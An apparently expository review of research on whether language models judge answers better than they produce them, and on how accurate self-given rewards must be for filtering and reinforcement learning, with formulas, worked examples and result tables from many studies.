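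The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models for the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and for a verdict on it. They asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a model could not do well by always agreeing. They also checked that the models had not begun to connect Hoibalbali with everything, for instance by asking whether it cures malaria. These wrong pairings were fairly easy to reject, since each combined an invented name with a real one. The researchers avoided pairing two invented names because such a statement has no definite truth value.

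In the first phase, all eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text, fell steadily, with no change that marked when the gap opened or closed.

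The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer. So if a model fails to recall a half-forgotten fact but accepts it when shown it, its judgment is probably more reliable than its answer.

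Updating a fact has the reverse effect. In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every sentence about a fact and continued training. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the training text never denied the old fact, and that real-world news seldom does either. If the new answer replaces the old one, the generator is right and the validator is wrong to accept the old one. Used as a filter, such a validator would let through old answers that the generator no longer gives.

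These validators probably respond to whether a question and an answer appeared together in training, which would explain all three results. Models learn this association with less training than recall requires and retain it for longer, but it doesn't indicate when one answer has replaced another.

### The same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3

Outsiders don't know what text commercial models were trained on, so Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. For each record, they tested whether the model could give the value, confirm the right value, and reject a wrong one. Wrong prices were off by up to 2%, wrong scores were off by up to 10 points, and wrong lottery draws had two of their five numbers changed.

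The results, in per cent, are averages over the three kinds of record at the lowest reasoning effort the researchers tested:

| Model | Right value given | Right value accepted | Wrong value rejected | Average of the two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
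| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 |

Models did poorly at both generating and verifying records with little coverage, such as old lottery draws. With more coverage, verification improved before generation, and the better models did well at both on recent share prices.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, but the raw difference between the columns is misleading because random guessing gets half the verdicts right and almost never produces the correct share price. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap in the table, 39 points, but its verdicts are less accurate than random guessing, so its validator hasn't preserved anything useful that its generator lost. Nano refused most requests for the less well-covered records, which seems sensible given that it never got one right, but no model ever refused to give a verdict.

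More reasoning didn't help the models recall anything. In GPT-5.4 mini, it raised the acceptance of right values from 71% to 91% and cut the rejection of wrong ones from 54% to 43%, so it mainly made the model accept more values, right or wrong. Some of the written reasoning shows how a validator may decide when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In one reply about a lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts often match the records they come from. In another, it decided that such precise numbers from two decades ago were probably a made-up test.

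To look for traces of superseded facts, Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The wrong songs were either random picks from near the top of the chart or songs that had held the same rank a few weeks before or after. The odds that GPT-5.4 rejected a wrong song were about 42% lower when it came from a nearby week, and for Gemini 3 Flash they were about 37% lower. Davidson and colleagues see this as a residue of the multi-verse state, but a model that only roughly remembers when a song was popular would make the same mistakes.

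GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong share price about 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If models from different companies share errors to this extent, a model's errors are unlikely to be independent of its own validator's.

### Evidence of weak validators

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues argued that a model's ability to generate can exceed its ability to understand what it generates. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In one version of each task the model wrote an answer, and in the other it had to choose the right answer from several. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers and worse than them at choosing.

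The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as the model would judge better than the model does. This can be true even if the model's judgments are more accurate than its answers. For example, West and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had to follow precise rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft" and whose seventh is "beach", it was often better at checking whether its text obeyed the rules than at obeying them.

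In their most striking result, GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong summaries belonged to other articles, but only 19% of the time when the alternatives were hard. Guessing among the five options would have been right 20% of the time. To make the hard alternatives, the researchers swapped up to two names or other details in an article and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 had therefore written the wrong summaries, while people had written the right ones. It may have overlooked the small errors or preferred its own style, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

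West and colleagues suggest that judging lags behind answering partly because training rewards a model directly for reproducing text and only indirectly for understanding it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested a related idea on three small Qwen2.5 models. Training the models to solve mathematics problems changed their accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training them to judge their own solutions raised that accuracy by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, and improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems did. The two kinds of training improved the largest model's judging almost equally, so judging may not always lag behind. The experiment shows that judging can be taught, but it doesn't show that a model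 can teach itself, because the rewards in both cases came from known answers.

The design closest to self-rewarding training is that of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They had a model write several answers to a question, then showed it all of them and asked it to choose the best. The measure is

gain = (average score of the chosen answer) − (average score of an answer picked at random)

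In 54 of 56 tests, covering models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, the gain from letting the model choose for itself was not significantly above zero. The average change was −1.0 percentage points on trivia questions and −0.8 on grade-school mathematics. The weakest model, Llama 2 7B, fell from 37% to 20% on trivia.

Jiang and colleagues treated "no gain" as the hypothesis to disprove, so failing to disprove it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Choosing among answers can help only when they include both right and wrong ones, and a strong model's answers to easy questions are nearly all right. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, rose from 93.6% to 94.3% in mathematics, where it had little room to improve. The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task. Two Flan models, which learned in pretraining to fill in missing passages, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and on a test of truthfulness. That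 fits the idea that ordinary pretraining favours generation, although Jiang and colleagues warn that these models also differ from the others in other ways.

### Models that can solve a problem but misjudge the answers

A model that can solve a problem doesn't always recognise the correct answer in someone else's work. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model answered the problems and, in a separate prompt, chose the better of two answers that it had not written. On problems they had solved correctly, the models chose the wrong answer 14% to 37% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

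In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x). Putting x = 4 into the equation gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the point is (8, 2). Qwen2.5-7B solved this, but as a judge it praised an answer that halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and criticised the one that got (8, 2).

The measure counts only cases in which the generator was right, so it can't show whether a model's answers or its judgments are right more often. Sun and colleagues also report how many problems each model solved and how many pairs it judged correctly, from which one can calculate how often it judged correctly on problems it had failed to solve. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B judged 66% of pairs correctly when it had solved the problem and about 68% when it had not. Its ability to solve a problem apparently had no effect on how accurately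 it judged, as if it had not tried to solve the problem while judging. That ability did help on the general-knowledge questions, where the figures were 66% and about 57%.

Giving the judge the correct answer raised average accuracy from 60% to 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67% to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, so most of the larger model's mistakes came from not having the answer while it judged. Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging it, with half the reward for the solution and half for the verdict. Its judging failures on problems it could solve fell from 37% to 21%. They fell to 30% when only the verdict was rewarded, and rose to 45% when only the solution was. These rewards relied on known answers and human preferences. After other kinds of training, a judge may still solve a problem but accept wrong answers to it.

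### Why the findings differ

Davidson and colleagues say their results don't contradict those of West and colleagues because the two studies looked at different classes of task, but this is only part of the explanation. Checking a rule about the seventh word of a sentence is easier than comparing two summaries of a long article. But Jiang and colleagues used trivia questions, which test factual recall as directly as basketball scores do, and found almost no benefit from the model's own judgments.

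The two studies differ more in their wrong answers than in their tasks. Davidson and colleagues took wrong answers from outside the model, while Jiang and colleagues used ones the model had produced. In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept the same models and trivia questions but replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question. The models then did far better than random picks from their own answers. Their knowledge hadn't changed, so a validator's accuracy can't be stated without specifying the wrong answers it was tested on. In a scaling study by Song and colleagues, models filtered their own answers and showed no gap on a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues attribute this result to sufficient training, but the source of the wrong answers may also explain it.

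Prompts matter too, since giving judges the correct answer affects their judgments. A judge that compares two answers without first working out its own may choose the one that looks more plausible. The results for GPT-5.4 show that more reasoning doesn't make up for facts the model lacks.

One narrow conflict remains, over facts the model has half learned. These are easier to recognise than to recall, but a model that is unsure of a fact will produce plausible wrong answers, which its validator may also find plausible. Davidson and colleagues define a measure for a validator judging the model's own answers, but they did not use it in their experiments. A developer can estimate g, t and f from questions with known answers to decide whether to trust the model's answers or its judgments. The wrong answers in that sample should be the model's own, because rates measured on mistakes from other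 sources are likely to overstate the validator's accuracy, as they would have for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Hard2Verify*.

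## How accurate a self-given reward has to be

A developer who knows a validator's true-positive and false-positive rates can work out whether its verdicts would make a useful reward. This may seem unnecessary, because a model that contradicts itself has already shown that its judgment is unreliable. That argument has three premises:

1. A reward must rank better answers above worse ones.
2. A model that rejects its own answer has made at least one mistake.
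3. Nothing inside the model shows whether the mistake is in the answer or in the verdict.

The conclusion is that nobody can trust a reward that such a model gives itself.

### Testing the argument from inconsistency

The first premise is too strong. A reward can be useful even if it sometimes ranks a wrong answer first, as long as right answers score higher on average.

The second premise is correct, and one can make it exact. When a validator rejects a right answer, the verdict is wrong. When it rejects a wrong answer, the answer is wrong. Each rejection therefore involves exactly one error. An acceptance involves either no error or two, because a validator that accepts a wrong answer adds its own mistake to the generator's. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right (called g earlier), and let t and f again be the shares of right and wrong answers that the validator accepts.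 Counting the errors gives

generator's error rate + validator's error rate = rate of disagreement + 2 · (1 − a) · f

The last term can't be negative, so the two error rates add up to at least the rate of disagreement. GPT-4's answers and judgments disagreed in 24.4% of Li and colleagues' arithmetic tests, so at least one of its two error rates there was 12.2% or more. An error in this sense can still be reasonable, as the race forecaster example showed.

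The formula's last term comes from wrong answers that the validator accepts. A count of contradictions misses them because the model's answer and its judgment agree. These errors matter most in a reward, since training makes accepted answers more common.

The third premise is true if the developer has only the model's answers and verdicts. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its validator accepts 60% of its answers. If the validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones (t = 0.8, f = 0.3), then 80% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 50% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones (t = 0.5, f = 0.75), only 50% are. Both validators disagree with the generator on 40% of its answers, but filtering by the first improves the output and filtering by the second makes it worse. The developer could find out which validator the model has by testing it on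 a sample of questions with known answers. This wouldn't identify the wrong verdicts on new questions, but a reward can be useful without that, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

### Why a useful validator has to reject something

Perfect agreement between a model's answers and its judgments would make the reward useless, because a validator that accepts every answer gives them all the same reward. A model can therefore learn from its own yes-or-no verdicts only if it rejects some of its answers.

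The rate of disagreement also limits how much accuracy can improve. If the validator rejects a share R of the answers, accuracy among the rest rises from a to a / (1 − R) in the best case, where every rejected answer is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and rejects 8% of its answers can reach 65.2% at most, and it would have to reject 40% to reach 100%.

A validator that rejects half of all answers at random improves nothing, so disagreement alone is not enough. If the reward is a probability, disagreement isn't strictly necessary either, because the validator can give right answers higher scores even when it would accept every answer.

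### When accepted answers are better than average

The share of accepted answers that are right is the validator's *precision*:

precision = a·t / ( a·t + (1 − a)·f )

The numerator is the share of all answers that are both right and accepted, and the denominator is the share accepted. Filtering helps if precision is greater than a. Dividing both sides by a and multiplying by the denominator gives t > a·t + (1 − a)·f. Subtracting a·t from both sides leaves (1 − a)·t > (1 − a)·f, which is true exactly when t > f. The validator therefore doesn't have to reach any particular level of accuracy. For example, filtering still helps when the validator rejects 90% of right answers, if it also rejects 95% of wrong ones.

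Here are two validators for a model that has written 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right:

| | t = 0.8, f = 0.3 | t = 0.9, f = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 480 | 540 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 380 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 60% | 92% |
| Precision | 80% | 58.7% |

The validator in the right-hand column agrees with the generator far more often and accepts more of the right answers, but keeping only the answers it accepts lowers accuracy from 60% to 58.7%. Its acceptance rate of 92% also greatly overstates the model's actual accuracy of 60%.

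Its verdicts still contain information. Of the 80 answers it rejects, 60 (75%) are right, so a developer who knew this would do better to keep the rejected answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a small set of questions with known answers is enough to correct for scores that tend to be higher for wrong answers.

The gain depends on the ratio of the two rates, because filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f. In the left-hand column, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 4 to 1. The same validator would raise accuracy from 10% to only 23%.

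Rates averaged over many questions can make a validator look more useful as a reward than it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its validator accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. It therefore accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), even though it gives all answers to the same question the same verdict. Those verdicts could help produce a cleaner set of training examples, but if they were used as a reward with the mean subtracted for each prompt, every reward would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

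### How much models gain from checking themselves

Song and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure, the *generation-verification gap*. Let π(y | x) be the generator's probability of writing the answer y to the question x, and let s(x, y) be the judge's score. A weight function w turns scores into weights, and these define a new distribution

π_w(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · w( s(x, y) )

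where ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If U is average quality according to ground truth, the gap is

gap = U(π_w) − U(π)

For a filter, w is 1 when the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. On a single question with right and wrong answers, the gap is precision minus a, which is 20 points for the first validator in the table and −1.3 points for the second. The *relative* gap divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible, then averages the results. A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5 because it is half of the possible rise to 100%.

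Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per question and judge them in several ways, including by the probability of the word "Correct" and by a score given after written reasoning. They tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had no further training as assistants. The results date from 2024:

- *Small models* such as Llama 2 7B gained nothing on mathematics problems with nearly all methods of judging. There were exceptions: Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points in one test that used the probability of "Correct".
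- *Pretraining compute* went with a larger relative gap when models reasoned before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend.
- *Repeated rounds* of filtering and retraining brought the gap close to zero after two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.
- *Factual recall* hardly improved. On a set of trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point, including the largest, which was right 41% of the time.
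- *Sudoku* puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid produced large gains, but only for the largest models. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B from 9% to 26%, while the versions with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing.

The Sudoku result shows that a given model can struggle to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudoku grids.

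The precision formula helps to explain why the gains run out. If t/f stayed at 0.8/0.3, three rounds would take a model from 60% to 80%, 91% and 97%. But if a validator always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and retraining reproduces the filtered answers exactly, then after one round the validator accepts every answer, right or wrong, so t and f are both 1. Consistent with this, the gap disappeared after one round when the judge was the probability of "Correct", which is fixed for a given answer. It lasted longer when the model wrote out new reasoning for each verdict.

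Song and colleagues found that some of the improvement in these loops came from models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from judging. This explained why the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher after one round than their original accuracy plus the gap.

Self-checking has not become more useful with newer models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from verification, defined as precision minus accuracy, for 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Models gained least from their own verdicts, more from those of other models in the same family, and most from those of a different family. The reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Training the Qwen models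 to reason also raised f for their own answers and reduced the gain.

Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already get most of the benefit by checking their work before they answer. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a rough way to detect checking, and four model families are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. It would also explain part of the apparent conflict with the upward trend of 2024. Another part may come from the choice of measure, since Lu and colleagues used the absolute gain, for which Song and colleagues had found no trend either. Both studies found that mathematics and logic puzzles gained more than questions that depend on knowledge.

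The minimum size at which a model can improve itself doesn't seem to be fixed, and probably depends on the task and the model family. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with known answers. A model with 1 billion failed to improve because it often rejected right answers (a low t) and then changed them to wrong ones. Self-training improved a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with two or three characters but didn't teach it to solve those with six to eight. The paper also cites successful self-training with models as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

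The same plateau appeared in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), where small models stopped improving as their answers became less varied. On harder mathematics problems, two of them became less accurate but more certain after several rounds.

### Reinforcement learning with random errors

Reinforcement learning does more than discard rejected answers: it lowers their probability. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what errors in the reward do to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. On average a right answer earns t and a wrong one f. Subtracting the mean removes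 whatever the two have in common, which leaves the difference

J = t − f

Statisticians call this Youden's index. In the simplest version of the analysis, an answer is either right or wrong, and p is the probability that the policy writes a wrong one. Training then changes p at the rate

− η · (J / σ) · [ p(1 − p) ]²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, p stays where it is, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The condition for success is the same as for filtering, t > f. Change is slow when p is near 0 or 1, because the policy then seldom writes both kinds of answer to the same prompt.

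Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and randomly flipped some of the results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, it solved these shares:

| t | f | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
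| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A judge that rejected 70% of right programs still helped, while one only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed the model's ability.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided J is positive. Their experiments were too short to show this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The conclusion also assumes no KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, their equations imply that the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller J makes the final policy less accurate.

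In the two runs with J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The equation can explain this at the start of training. When 87% of programs are wrong, σ is about 0.19 if the judge's only mistakes are rejecting right programs and 0.44 if its only mistakes are accepting wrong ones, so updates are more than twice as large with the first judge. Rad and colleagues cite the result as support for their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the reverse, with convergence fastest when the judge never rejects a right answer.

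*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs in which the judge rejected correct programs and accepted incorrect ones at different rates. The best unit-test score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.843 when the judge rejected 50% of correct programs and accepted 40% of incorrect ones (J = 0.1), and 0.781 when both rates were 50%. Swapping the two rates made little difference, and the paper doesn't conclude that either kind of error is worse in general. Nearly every score is the highest reached in a single run, so the scores don't show any later decline.

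### Why a model's own errors are different

These experiments used random errors, but when a model judges itself, its judging errors are related to its answering errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. The most damaging errors are false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger, because training can raise f even if it starts low.

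Even for random errors, J is an incomplete guide. In experiments covered by the review, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still positive.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested a case closer to self-given rewards by putting a model's own wrong answers in the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Under the J rule, an entirely wrong key should have led to collapse. The milder outcome shows that one pair of error rates can't describe what happens when mistakes depend on the question.

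A developer can correct a reward for random errors if they know t, the fraction of right answers accepted, and f, the fraction of wrong answers accepted. Replacing the reward r with (r − f) / (t − f) gives right answers an average of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. The correction also magnifies chance variation when t and f are close. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed on Zhu and Kang's data even with the true error rates, because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted.

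Yan and colleagues (2026), also in the review, tested judges on their benchmark *VerifyBench*. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, and judges with 92% or more improved it. If half the benchmark's answers were right, an accuracy of 81% would mean J = 0.62, which should have been more than enough for improvement. It wasn't, probably because the judges were less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's. These judges also had the correct answer in front of them, which a model judging its own work normally does not. The two percentages come from one setting and aren't general limits, but they suggest that a judge needs to score well above the theoretical minimum on a fixed test.

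Naturally occurring errors can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak unit tests, which accept some incorrect programs, with training on stronger ones. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed performance on new problems, and the incorrect programs they accepted did not become more common. This is what the theory predicts for a positive J. The training reward was still a poor measure of progress, since close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs.

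### Inconsistent reward models and the policies they train

Two older studies traced inconsistencies in a reward through to the policy trained on it. Both used separate reward models, so neither concerns a model whose own answers and judgments disagree. They show how important the first premise is, that a reward must rank better answers higher.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of similar questions, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. Given one question and both answers, a consistent reward model should score the matching answer higher. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did so 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with about 83% for people. Yet the same models agreed with human preferences 75.6% of the time on ordinary test data.

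In a second test, the reward model scored one answer paired with each of the two questions. It gave the matching question the higher score 49.4% of the time. This failure is less serious because RLHF only compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could fail this test completely and still rank the answers to each prompt perfectly.

Shen and colleagues then trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions, the first with a standard reward model and the second with one also trained on such pairs. People preferred the second policy's answers 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1%, and were otherwise unsure. Ratings for usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but ratings for factual accuracy rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, because the extra training may also have made the reward model more accurate in other ways.

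Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, built ten reward models and ten policies of varying quality from Llama 2 7B and trained every combination. Better reward models produced better results only up to a point. To find out why, the researchers collected two of the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts and asked people which answer in each pair they preferred. The best reward model could tell good answers from bad ones in its dataset, but it disagreed with people on 35% to 40% of the pairs that the policies had written. Some of this is probably ordinary human disagreement, like that among InstructGPT's contractors. The rest measurably harmed training. When the researchers removed the prompts on which the reward model and people disagreed, training on the smaller set produced a significantly better policy.

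## Rewards taken from the model's own confidence

A developer can avoid contradictions between a model's answers and its verdicts by computing the reward from the answers instead of asking for a verdict. The reward can be based on how probable the model's answer was or how many of its other answers agree with it. Such a reward can't contradict the model's preferred answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

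### Measures of confidence and agreement

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas researchers have used. Let an answer have L tokens, let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the i-th token it wrote, and let πᵢ be the model's distribution over all possible tokens at that position. A small example is a two-token answer from a vocabulary of two tokens, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.5.

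| Reward | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L | 0.45 |
| Average log-probability | (1/L) · Σ log pᵢ | −0.40 |
| Negative entropy | −(1/L) · Σ H(πᵢ) | −0.51 |
| Self-certainty | (1/L) · Σ KL(U ‖ πᵢ) | 0.26 |

H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. U is the distribution in which all tokens are equally likely, so self-certainty is zero when the model's distribution equals U. All four rewards rise as the model becomes more certain.

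*Majority voting* ignores the wording and compares only final answers. The model writes N solutions to a problem, and

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common final answer, and 0 otherwise.

If five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 10, the five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. A softer version rewards each solution with its answer's share of the vote, here 5/8, 2/8 or 1/8.

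On any one question, the vote either classifies every answer correctly or does worse than chance. If 12 is right, it accepts every right answer and no wrong one, so J = t − f = 1. If 15 is right, it rejects both right answers and accepts five of the six wrong ones, so J = −0.83. Training makes 12 more common whether or not it is right.

### Sharpening

Training a model on its own confidence can't add information to it, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can still save computation. They define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model toward the answers it already rates highly, and they mainly study the log-probability of the whole answer as the rating.

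A model writes one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable answer. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance, but calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy. A developer can therefore sample 50 answers for each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune the model on the answers kept. After fine-tuning, the model needs only one attempt to write the kind of answer that used to take 50.

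Reinforcement learning leads to the same place. With log π₀(y | x) as the reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If three answers start with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, then β = 0.25 raises each to the fifth power and gives 62%, 32% and 6% after rescaling. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 81%, 19% and 0.5%. The order never changes, and if the right answer is the one that starts at 35%, sharpening makes it less likely.

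Sampling can find the most probable answer, y*(x), only if the model writes it reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure this by the *coverage coefficient*

C = E[ 1 / π₀( y*(x) | x ) ]

where the average is over questions. If y* has a probability of 5% on every question, C is 20, and y* turns up about once in 20 attempts. Difficult questions dominate the average: if y* has a probability of 50% on half the questions and 0.1% on the rest, C is 501.

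They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs at least on the order of

C · log|Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)) )

samples. Here |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from, and ε is the share of questions on which the trained model may fail to give y* a probability above one half. Fine-tuning on the most probable of N answers comes close to this limit. Long answers can make C enormous, since even the likeliest has a tiny probability, so Huang and colleagues also give a version that accepts answers nearly as probable as y*. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do without coverage, but only under further assumptions about the class of models.

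The coverage condition does not establish whether probable answers are also correct. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven general-purpose models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open ones. Right answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for every model and task they examined. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers always beat drawing one at random, but only sometimes beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Choosing by probability failed when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, and when the method favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

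Fine-tuning kept part of the benefit. It raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, over greedy decoding by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logical deduction and 2% on grade-school mathematics. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

### A guarantee of stability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds. In round t, the current model π_t writes pairs of answers to n prompts, and the reward is its own log-probability,

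r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

A variant of DPO then trains the next model. Fu and colleagues describe the state of the model by its *condition number*

κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t( y_t*(x) | x ) ]

where y_t* is the answer that π_t itself finds most probable. This is the coverage coefficient again, computed for the current model. It is 1 when the model is completely certain on every question and large when its probability is spread thinly.

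Their first theorem says that one round can fail. For some difficult problem, whatever the algorithm,

P[ π₁( y₁*(x) | x ) ≤ ½ ] ≳ √( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over a million answers has a κ₀ of about a million, so one round is unreliable unless n is much larger than that.

The second theorem concerns T rounds. With high probability,

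P[ π_T( y_T*(x) | x ) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ ( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two answers. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, which is how Fu and colleagues explain why repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

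In both theorems, failure means that the model lacks confidence in its own favourite answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia with 99% probability counts as a success. The theorems therefore guarantee stability, but they guarantee correctness only where the favourite answer is right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim at "an external true preference", but they describe the later rounds as improving performance, which the theorems don't support.

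Even the claim about a poor start is weaker than it looks. Because c covers every round, including round 0, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the constant term, 1/√c, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. Defining c over only the later rounds would remove this problem, but the theorem would then assume much of the confidence it is supposed to establish.

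The proof also concerns a log-probability reward, which by definition ranks the most probable answer first. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models instead scored their answers in writing, and a written score can rank an improbable answer first.

### Where majority voting leads

He and colleagues prove a similar result for majority voting. Let p be the share of solutions that end in the most common answer. If a round of training went all the way to the optimum of the RLHF objective, the new share would be

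p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, the share of the answer 12 in the example above would rise from 63% to 82% and then to 92%. Real updates raise it by less. But as long as 12 remains the most common answer and training keeps raising its share, that share approaches 100% and the solutions that end in 15 disappear, even if 15 is correct.

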